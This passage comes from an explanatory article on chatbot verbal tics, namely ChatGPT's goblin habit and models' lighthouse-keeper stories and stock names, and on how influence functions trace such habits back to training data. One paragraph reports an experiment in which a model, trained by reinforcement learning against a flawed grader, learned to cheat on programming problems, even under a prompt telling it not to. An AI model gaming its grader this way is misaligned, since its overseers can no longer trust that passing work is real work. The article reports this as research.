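OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading anyway, it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training with and without that prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. This is possible because the same weights produce every personality, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely in one can make it more likely in all.

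However, this result is hard to reconcile with the figures from ChatGPT. When two rates grow by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. If goblins went from 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers and from 0.02% to 0.1% of the rest, both rates would be five times higher, and the Nerdy rate would still be 50 times the other. In ChatGPT, mentions rose fortyfold under Nerdy and by 64% under the default personality, so equal growth can't have produced the gap. Perhaps OpenAI tracked the habit on prompts unlike those people send, or later training reduced it in ordinary answers. OpenAI doesn't discuss the difference. A second cause that raised goblin mentions everywhere would also produce matching curves, so the curves are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear.

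OpenAI also describes a slower route, through the reuse of the model's own answers:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

The next round of reinforcement learning then has more goblins to reward. The tic can also lose its connection to the persona at the fourth step, because if a Nerdy answer enters the supervised fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt, the model learns it as an ordinary way for an assistant to talk. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. It doesn't say how many, whether they came from Nerdy rollouts, or how many a dataset of that size would normally contain.

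Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran the closest thing to an outside test. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer everyday requests using the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt plus an instruction to always include a goblin. A request for the time in Perth produced a warning about "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on the answers, each copy with a different system prompt, and measured how often each copy mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under others.

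When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. Training under a more distinctive persona gave a very different result, which also depended on what the model had learned before. These are averages over three personas:

| Training on goblin answers | Goblins under the persona | Goblins under other prompts |
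|---|---|---|
| Under a persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a model to mention goblins under a persona barely changed how often it mentioned them under other prompts, unless the ordinary assistant already mentioned them habitually. In that case, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts rose from 46.4% to 68.0%.

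Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes this persona should therefore affect behaviour under other prompts, while the effects of training under a very different persona should mostly stay with that persona. The researchers averaged the model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt, then measured the distance from the average with no system prompt. Across four behaviours, the greater this distance was before training, the less the trained behaviour tended to spread (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). The correlation varied between behaviours, so distance is a rough guide to how far a behaviour will spread.

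If ChatGPT works the same way, the Nerdy reward might have stayed harmless in a model whose default personality didn't already mention goblins. But "goblin" was already becoming more common across ChatGPT after GPT-5.1, months before OpenAI noticed the link to Nerdy. Reused rollouts would have made the problem worse by training the default personality directly. I'd put more weight on this route than on direct transfer alone, although the experiments only loosely match OpenAI's case because the models were small and every training answer contained a goblin.

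They also used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may spread habits more readily. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on programming problems with a flawed grader, under a prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The model learned to cheat in 49.8% of its answers. It cheated about as often under other prompts, including 53.6% of the time under one that told it not to. However, this experiment rewarded cheating rather than a verbal tic like mentioning goblins, and a Python programmer may be closer to the default persona than a playful mentor is.

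The researchers mostly confined the goblins to the training prompt by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. The penalty grew as the model's answers without a system prompt drifted from those of the original model. Llama then mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt but in only 6.1% under the other prompts, down from 50.5% without the penalty. A company could perhaps use a similar penalty to give one personality its quirks without passing them on to the others.

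### GPT-5.5 had more goblins, not fewer

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when Nerdy was retired. The earlier figures imply a fall of about two-thirds, if former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everybody else. The drop confirms that the personality prompted many of the mentions, but it doesn't test the reward's effect, because retiring a prompt doesn't change what a model has learned.

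GPT-5.5 is harder for OpenAI to explain. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The goblins in its SFT data are consistent with that explanation, and because of the loop, a habit can continue without the persona that started it. But the increase could also have come from another cause that OpenAI hadn't found and that was still active.

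The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's stopgap was an instruction in the Codex prompt not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public when OpenAI posted a Codex file on GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that Nik Pash, who works on Codex, confirmed that the goblins were one of the reasons for the ban. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

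There is some outside evidence of the increase. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, plotted the use of "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" by successive GPT models and said its own traffic confirmed the pattern. Arena added no instruction telling the models to avoid mentioning creatures.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a quick experiment in which its author sent five GPT models a few short prompts, ten times each. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers, and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took this as evidence that training from human feedback was not the cause, but then added a link to OpenAI's explanation and a note that Alexander seemed to have been right.

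Ten answers are too few to rule out much, because a model that mentions goblins in a quarter of its answers will still produce ten in a row without one about 6% of the time. The other prompts asked for goblins too directly. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten. GPT-5.5, the model that needed a ban on goblins, chose "garden" nine times and never chose "goblin".

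OpenAI hasn't published a retraining test. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even a later model with no goblins wouldn't show which change had worked. Separating their effects would take four training runs: one with both the reward and the reused answers, one with neither, and one with each alone. If goblins spread beyond Nerdy in the run with only the reward, the transfer would be direct. If they spread only when the reused answers were present, those answers would be the cause. Four full runs of a frontier model would be very expensive, but a smaller model might be enough. Other researchers have since planted goblins in open training data to test tracing methods against a known cause.

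It isn't clear whether the GPT-6 models still have the habit, and nobody seems to have published a count of goblin mentions for them or for GPT-5.6. The review by Wu and colleagues, which runs to 1 October 2026, includes complaints that GPT-6 Astra writes dense prose and repeats explanations, but none about goblins. This is only weak evidence that the habit has gone, because the review drew on few accounts of GPT-6 and the reviewers searched for general terms such as "verbal tics" and "slop".

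A fairly cheap check would be to ask GPT-5.5 and a GPT-6 model the same 10,000 ordinary questions with no system prompt. If GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in 30 answers and GPT-6 in none, the newer model's true rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000, about a tenth of GPT-5.5's rate.

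## Why do chatbots write about Elias the lighthouse keeper?

OpenAI could search its own rewards for the source of the goblins. The lighthouse keeper is harder to trace because models from several companies write about lighthouses, so no single company's reward can explain the habit.

The software engineer Daniel May noticed the pattern in early 2026. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026) reports that May typed "tell me a story" into several chatbots, including Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, and often got stories about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. People only began searching for "Elias Thorne", the full name chatbots often give the character, in late 2025, according to Google's figures.

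### The same story from four models

Hamilton and Mimno, of Cornell University, measured the habit that May had noticed. They sent five bare requests, such as "Write a story", to four models: Olmo 3 7B Think, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories totaling about 12.8 million words.

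To find out what the stories had in common, they plotted separate coverage curves for names, locations and professions. A coverage curve shows how the share of stories containing at least one listed word grows as the list gets longer. It rises steeply at first, then flattens once most new words appear only in stories the list already covers. Hamilton and Mimno split each curve at the points where its behaviour changed and kept the words in the first segment. That left three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one location (lighthouse) and seven professions (keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor). Because each category had its own cutoff, the list includes "Mara" but not "village", which appeared in more stories but fell into the second segment for locations.

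At least one of the eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), a news report from October, gave the same figures. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* exaggerated them by putting Elias the lighthouse keeper in two-thirds of the stories, when 66.6% is the share containing at least one of the words "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper".

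The words were chosen to cover these stories, so their high coverage is expected, and the comparison with human writing matters more. Hamilton and Mimno counted the same words in 272,600 stories people posted on Reddit in reply to writing prompts. "Lighthouse" appeared in 235 of them and "Elias" in 50. The counts for all eleven words add up to 3,890, so at most 1.4% of the human stories contain any of them.

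That comparison is a little unfair, because a prompt about a vampire dentist leaves a writer less room to bring in a lighthouse, while the models could write about anything. A better baseline would be stories from thousands of people who were given no topic. But the gap is so large that this baseline is unlikely to close it.

Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models. That may be true of the eleven words as a group, but the names differ enormously:

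| Mentions per million words | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

Claude wrote about lighthouses more than any other model but hardly ever named a character Elias. At Claude's rate, all 12.8 million words would contain only about 120 mentions of the name. Most of the Eliases came from Gemini, while GPT-5.4 Mini used Mara more often and Olmo used Elara. An explanation therefore has to account for why all four models write about lighthouses but mostly use different names.

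### Counting Elias in the training data

The simplest way to look for a source is to count how often the suspicious words occur in the training data. "Elias" occurred 2,483 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and 52.7 in the fiction from Olmo 3's post-training data. Olmo is the only one of the four models whose training data Hamilton and Mimno could inspect.

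On these figures, the models used the name about 47 times as often as the post-training fiction did, but this compares four models' stories with one model's training data, and Gemini raises the average. Olmo's rate of 893 per million is about 17 times the rate in its post-training fiction, which is in turn about 20 times the rate in the novels. On a logarithmic scale, the post-training fiction is therefore about halfway between published novels and Olmo's stories.

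Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contained any of the eleven words. If Olmo wrote each kind of story as often as it appeared in this data, about one in 25 of its stories would contain one of the words. The actual share was far higher, so overall frequency can't explain the habit by itself.

An overall frequency can also mislead, because the model learns which answers go with which requests. Many of the post-training stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content, presumably because users asked for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 100 of the 78,958 stories answered a bare "Tell me a story", and that 80 of those had a lighthouse. Lighthouses would be extremely rare in the whole dataset, but a model that matched the data exactly would write about them in 80% of its answers to that request. The most informative count would be the share of lighthouses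 among answers to requests as bare as the five in the experiment.

The words were more common in data from the later stages of training, appearing in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This makes the preference stages a plausible source of the habit, especially as a few examples can have a large effect there. If the three percentages describe separate parts of the 78,958 stories, only about a thousand stories from the two later stages contained any of the words.

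However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers in the preference data, and the effect of DPO also depends on the rejected ones. If 8% of the rejected stories also contained the words, the pairs might not train the model to prefer lighthouses, though they probably would if only 2% did. The rise from stage to stage could also be a result of the habit. If models that already tended to write about lighthouses wrote more of the later data, the words would be more common there even if training on that data didn't strengthen the habit.

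Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment training may steer models towards familiar, broadly acceptable stories. A model trained to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content has to write about something else, and a kindly lighthouse keeper is unlikely to offend anyone. This conjecture might explain why models avoid some stories, but it doesn't explain why they write about a lighthouse keeper in particular, since a story about a gardener or a bus driver would be just as safe.

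Researchers could test the suspicion about preference training without training anything, by sending the same five requests to the Olmo 3 checkpoint from each stage. If lighthouses were already in half the stories after SFT, preference training couldn't have introduced them. Hamilton and Mimno did no retraining, but if lighthouses became much more common after DPO, the next step would be to retrain the model without the roughly thousand suspected stories in the later stages. Formal influence estimates, which try to measure how much each example changed the model, could first narrow down which stories to remove.

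### Did human raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

"Delve" posed the same puzzle earlier, as a word that is common in a model's writing but rare in its likely sources. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found that the rate of "delves" rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

Many words become more common for obvious reasons, as "omicron" did during the pandemic. Juzek and Ward set such words aside and kept the 50 fastest-rising words that remained. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 use summaries to write new versions of about 10,000 abstracts from 2020. The new versions used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the originals did. These 21 "focal words" included "delves", "showcasing" and "underscores".

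They searched preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia as stand-ins for ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. None of this text used the words nearly as often as ChatGPT did. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from raters who spoke varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, where the word was supposedly common. They found no support for this in a collection of texts from different English-speaking countries. But most countries' samples had only about a million words, and the four forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words in the 2020 abstracts. A country whose writers used it three times as often would be expected to supply about three examples, too few to distinguish from chance.

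So Juzek and Ward tested whether human raters prefer the words wherever they appear. In their first experiment, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without focal words. The 607 relevant ratings showed no significant preference overall. When the abstract with focal words used "delve" in its first sentence, people tended to choose the other one, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

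Their 2025 experiment avoided that problem by leaving out all 21 focal words, including "delve", and testing other words that Llama's assistant version uses more than its base version does. Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, scored each version by how many of these words it contained, and picked 30 pairs with a large difference in score and nearly equal length. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favored the version with more of the overused words.

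Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but that test treats the ratings as independent, even though they came from only 30 pairs of texts and each person rated up to 20 of them. They also fit a model that allows for differences between people and between texts, which gives the same estimate, 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2. But that z-score measures the distance from zero, and people with no preference would score 0.5. The estimate and its z-score imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. If people had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

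"Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word between the two versions of Llama, but when the high-scoring text contained it, raters chose that text only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that people may have recognised the word as typical of AI. Even if they did, the experiment provides no evidence that raters like the most overused word on the list.

If raters really do have a slight preference, training could turn it into a strong habit. The standard theory behind DPO assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the odds of a rater choosing one answer over another depend on the difference between their scores. Training that reached its ideal endpoint would then multiply the model's odds of giving the preferred answer instead of the other by

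(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the answer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With p = 0.524 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.6. With β = 0.02, they rise by a factor of about 120, enough to raise one kind of answer from 3% to 79% of the total.

Real training doesn't reach that endpoint exactly, and a company might not choose such a low β. But the calculation shows how lighthouse stories could dominate a model's answers even if they make up only 3% of the data and raters prefer them only slightly. It is still unknown whether raters do prefer them, since Juzek and Ward tested scientific abstracts.

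### How rival models could inherit a habit

If raters everywhere have similar tastes, different companies' chatbots could all write about the same lighthouse keeper without any copying. Hamilton thinks copying is more likely. "Model development today is like a big family tree," he told Cole, because developers use models, including other companies', to write much of their training data.

Hamilton puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at the root. Of the million ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, 166 include the name "Elias". The proposed route to newer models has several steps:

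1. GPT-3.5 writes some stories in the lighthouse style.
2. WildChat preserves them along with the users' requests.
3. Developers train new models on WildChat, and those models learn the style.
4. Developers use the new models to write further training data, which contains more such stories.

By the last step, a company's chatbot could pick up the habit even if the company never used WildChat. Deleting WildChat from the training data wouldn't necessarily remove the habit either, because the copies would remain.

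Elias appears in only about 1 in 6,000 WildChat conversations. His share of the stories is higher, since most people don't ask ChatGPT for fiction, but the habit would still have had to become much more common between those conversations and the chatbots trained on them. Preference training could have amplified it. Hamilton and Mimno traced related stories to post-training data derived from WildChat, which supports the idea that the habit spread through that data but doesn't show that those stories changed any model.

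*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* showed that the third step can work in general, since two models became hard to tell apart after training on the same ChatGPT dialogues. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives a more specific example in its study of the experts that chatbots invent when asked for a fictional scientist. The investigation began with models fine-tuned on text written by Claude Sonnet. A method that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning kept turning up a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in five unrelated subject areas. Claude had used her as its default fictional expert, and the name had passed into the other models with the data. Because the method exaggerates, this doesn't show how often those models would mention her in ordinary use.

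Brzozowski and Chung then sent 30 requests for a single fictional expert to various models. Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93%. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, but none used the name in more than 23%.

The name a model favours also depends on the character's job. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test by Jochen Voss in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times. When they asked the same model for a single expert, usually a researcher, it never used that name.

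They argue that some of these characters come in pairs, with Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appearing together far more often than chance would predict. Their main example is fairly weak. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for two experts, Vasquez appeared in 60% of the 30 answers and Chen in 30%, so chance would put both names in about 5 answers (18%). Both names actually appeared in 7 (23%). The evidence is better across all nine Claude versions, where the pair appeared 26 times and chance would predict about 13. But the 30 requests were all different, and some may have been more likely to bring out both names.

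The couple has become rarer in newer versions of Claude. Elena Vasquez appeared in about two-thirds of single-expert answers from Sonnet 4 but 6% of those from Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the drop as active suppression by Anthropic, but a change in training data could have had the same effect unintentionally. The decline also wasn't steady, since Opus 4.5 used her name more than Opus 4.1 did. Developers can suppress names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), one technique cut the most common names from 30–75 occurrences in 200 stories to 3–13. A low count in a new model therefore doesn't show that anyone removed the original cause.

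### Telling inheritance from convergence

The names provide some evidence about which habits models have copied. Several models might well choose a lighthouse independently, because it is an obvious setting for a short story about a lonely hero and a storm. They are less likely to invent the same unusual name independently. Similarly, a teacher has more reason to suspect copying when two students make the same peculiar mistake than when they give the same correct answer.

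By this standard, the name Elias Thorne seems partly specific to Google's models. Most of the Eliases in the lighthouse study came from Gemini, and so did Aris Thorne. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also found "Elias Thorne" in stories by Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Elara is more likely to have been copied between companies, since the name is common in Olmo and Gemma output and GPT produces "Elara Voss". But Brzozowski and Chung cite Laura Wattenberg, who explains such names by their sound. If many models tend to produce soft, vaguely fantastical names for heroines, more than one could have arrived at Elara independently.

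One blogger attributed Gemini's Dr Thorne to a science-fiction dataset in which "Dr. Thorne" appears 204 times. Another derived Elara Voss from Lilian Voss in *World of Warcraft* and Elara Dorne in a *Star Wars* game. Both suggestions could be right, but matches found by hand don't settle where a name came from, because you can find the parts of almost any name if you search enough text.

The dates when different models first showed the habit would be stronger evidence. If models inherit the habit, it should appear only after their developers could have trained them on text from an earlier model that had it, whereas if models develop it independently, it should also appear in those with no such ancestor. Old models are easy to test when their weights are public, but their developers often haven't said which synthetic data they used.

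A retraining test could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers would take a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release and fine-tune two copies on the same requests, one with answers written by people and the other with answers from a model that often writes about lighthouses. If only the second copy wrote about lighthouses, the result would support inheritance. If both did, the habit would probably come from pretraining or from something the requests have in common. Training the first copy further on human raters' preferences would then test whether those preferences alone can produce the habit.

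The base model has to be that old because chatbots' favourite names are now all over the web. On Zenodo, a repository where researchers deposit papers, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records attributed to two nonexistent journals. They searched by journal title, and the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. In August 2026, 404 Media reported that a company selling AI-generated medical research listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026). Books credited to Elias Thorne are for sale on Amazon, including handbooks on alternative cancer treatments. A model post-trained without synthetic data could still pick up both characters from an ordinary crawl of the web.

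Even conclusive evidence that models copied the lighthouse stories from earlier models would not explain where the stories first came from. WildChat can show that GPT-3.5 was already writing them, but GPT-3.5 had no earlier ChatGPT to copy, and OpenAI has not released the model's training data.

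## How is the influence of one training example calculated?

Olmo 3's later training data may contain about a thousand stories with a lighthouse, an Elias or another of the suspicious words. Any of them could have helped create the habit. One story's influence is the difference between how often the model writes about lighthouses when trained with the story and when trained without it. In principle, this could be measured by retraining the model. Koh and Liang (2017) start from the same counterfactual in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asking how a model's predictions would change if it had never been trained on a particular example.

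Repeating post-training to measure each example's influence is too expensive. Repeating Olmo 3 Think's post-training once would cost about $440,000, assuming the cost of the full training process was spread evenly over time. Testing a thousand stories one at a time would cost about $440 million.

Even retraining the model without one story wouldn't be enough to measure that story's influence, because training is partly random. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that the same data can produce different models if the starting weights or the order of the examples change. Removing one story from a large dataset probably changes the model less than this randomness does, so each comparison would need many training runs with the story and many without it.

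### Replacing the second training run with a formula

Koh and Liang borrowed a shortcut from statistics, the *influence function*. Instead of removing an example, it asks what would happen if the example counted very slightly more. The formula needs a few symbols:

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- L(z) is the *loss* on a training example z, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. For text, it is usually the average of −log(probability) over the tokens.
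- q is the *query*, the output that we want to explain, and L(q) is the loss on it.
- ∇L is the *gradient*, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.
- H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.
- n is the number of training examples.

Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower it further. Now give z a little extra weight, ε. The best weights move slightly, to wherever the new total gradient is zero:

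(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ) + ε ∇L(z) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0. The weights therefore move at the rate dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. To see what this does to the query, multiply by the query's gradient:

dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The ᵀ means the lists multiply into a single number. If that number is negative, extra weight on z lowers the loss on q, so z makes the output more likely. Researchers often drop the minus sign and use ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) as the *influence score*, so that helpful examples score above zero. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, which should raise the loss on q by about the score divided by n.

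A model with two weights shows what H does. Let ∇L(q) = (1, 1), and let H have 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has 0.5 and 2 on the diagonal.

| Training example | Gradient | Plain dot product with ∇L(q) | Score adjusted for curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 |
| B | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.65 |

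Taking the curvature into account reverses the ranking, so that B looks more influential than A. The loss curves steeply along the first weight, so the rest of the data keep A from moving it far. The loss curves less along the second weight, which B mostly affects, so B can move it further. With 1,000 training examples, removing B should raise the loss on q by about 0.00065, and removing A by about 0.0004.

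Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They retrained it without each of the 500 highest-scoring images in turn, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is true of that classifier but not of a language model. A language model's training also usually stops before reaching any minimum. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the score for a neural network approximates how the trained model would respond to extra weight on the example, rather than directly predicting the effect of retraining without it.

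### Fitting the calculation to a large model

H has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid storing H by computing its products with vectors and combining them to approximate H⁻¹∇L(q). Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. The approximation is needed only once per query, but every training example still needs its own gradient, which contains 7 billion numbers.

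Later methods simplify the curvature further. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, approximates curvature separately for each layer. The crudest method ignores curvature and takes the plain dot product, which would have ranked A above B.

Other methods shrink the gradients. TRAK, from the same year, uses a random projection to turn each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving dot products. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) similarly assigns each weight's gradient value to one of 65,536 buckets, flips some signs at random, and adds up each bucket. An earlier version of the code kept only the gradient values for the first 65,536 weights. Those weights covered only about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary and missed the token under investigation, so every score from that version was meaningless.

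A third approach follows the training run itself. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up dot products between the query's gradient and the example's gradient at several checkpoints. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, goes much further and calculates the exact derivative:

1. Measure how the query depends on the final weights.
2. Reload the last training step and calculate how each example in it affected the query through that step.
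3. Work out how the query depends on the weights before that step.
4. Repeat back to the beginning, then add up each example's contributions.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses with those MAGIC predicted. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a version of Gemma 2B fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

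In practice, each query at this accuracy takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and some training procedures need changes before small adjustments to the data have smooth effects. Methods that follow the training run only approximately need less computation but introduce errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that these errors depend on the learning rate and the length of the run, and proposes a correction for AdamW, a common training algorithm.

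### Turning a habit into a query

So far the query has been one piece of text. If that text were a ChatGPT answer about databases that mentions a goblin, the most influential training examples might well be about databases, since most of the answer is. To explain the habit, the query should be the probability that the model mentions a goblin.

This is possible because influence doesn't have to concern a loss. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines it for any behaviour that one can measure with a differentiable function. Let P be the probability that an answer mentions a goblin, averaged over many prompts. A single answer either mentions one or doesn't, which isn't differentiable, but P changes smoothly as the weights change. For each prompt, P is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that contain a goblin. Since the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p, we get:

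∇P = E[1(mention) ∇log p(answer | prompt)]

Here E is the average over prompts and over answers sampled from the model, and 1(mention) equals 1 if the answer mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the general form of this identity, which reinforcement learning uses with a reward in place of 1(mention). Extra weight on a training example z changes the rate of mention by −∇PᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of weight. The minus sign stays this time, so a positive result means that the extra weight makes the model mention goblins more often.

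Researchers would sample answers, add up the gradients of those that mention goblins, and divide by the total number of answers. If 30 answers out of 10,000 mention one, the estimate uses only the gradients from those 30. Sampling from a version of the model that mentions goblins more often may help. Researchers would then multiply each answer's contribution by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the modified one. But these ratios can vary enormously for long answers, so a few answers could still determine most of the estimate.

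For a single prompt, the formula can also be rearranged:

∇P = P(1 − P) × (average gradient of log p for answers with goblins − average for answers without)

Anything the two kinds of answer share, such as their layout, therefore tends to cancel. This helps because layout affects gradients surprisingly strongly. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same kind of answer format had a similarity of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect alignment. Gradients from the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a similarity near zero. The researchers also found that LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data, picked single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool when choosing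 examples for a multiple-choice test. A query made only from goblin answers in bullet points could easily turn up training examples with bullet points and no goblins.

Because P is a single number, MAGIC would need only one backward pass for the whole habit, however many prompts were used to calculate P. If MAGIC's usual cost held at that scale, the calculation would cost between $1.3 million and $2.2 million for Olmo's post-training. It would score every training example at once, while testing the thousand suspected stories separately would cost hundreds of times more.

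### When the training example is a pair

In supervised fine-tuning, L(z) is the loss on one example answer. In DPO, each example contains a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the loss, which for one pair is:

L = −log σ(Δ)

Δ = β log[p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)]

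The current model gives an answer probability p, and a fixed reference copy, usually the model before DPO, gives the same answer probability p₀. As before, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. The function σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by increasing Δ, which measures how much the chosen answer's probability has grown relative to the rejected one's.

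Taking the gradient of this loss and putting it into the influence formula gives the effect of extra weight on one pair:

β(1 − σ(Δ)) × ∇PᵀH⁻¹[∇log p(y⁺|x) − ∇log p(y⁻|x)]

The bracket contains the difference between the two answers. If both stories are about lighthouses, their contributions to the lighthouse habit largely cancel. If only the rejected story is about lighthouses, training on the pair should make the model write about them less often.

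The factor in front, 1 − σ(Δ), shrinks as the model learns a pair. It is 0.5 at the start of DPO, when Δ is 0, and about 0.05 by the time Δ reaches 3. A pair that changed the model a great deal can therefore look unimportant at the end of training. Calculating the scores at an earlier checkpoint, or tracking them throughout the run, reduces this problem.

These calculations are slow even for small models. Zhang and colleagues needed about ten hours on one H100 processor to score 5,000 pairs for a version of Llama with 1 billion weights, even without adjusting for curvature.

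### How accurate are the estimates?

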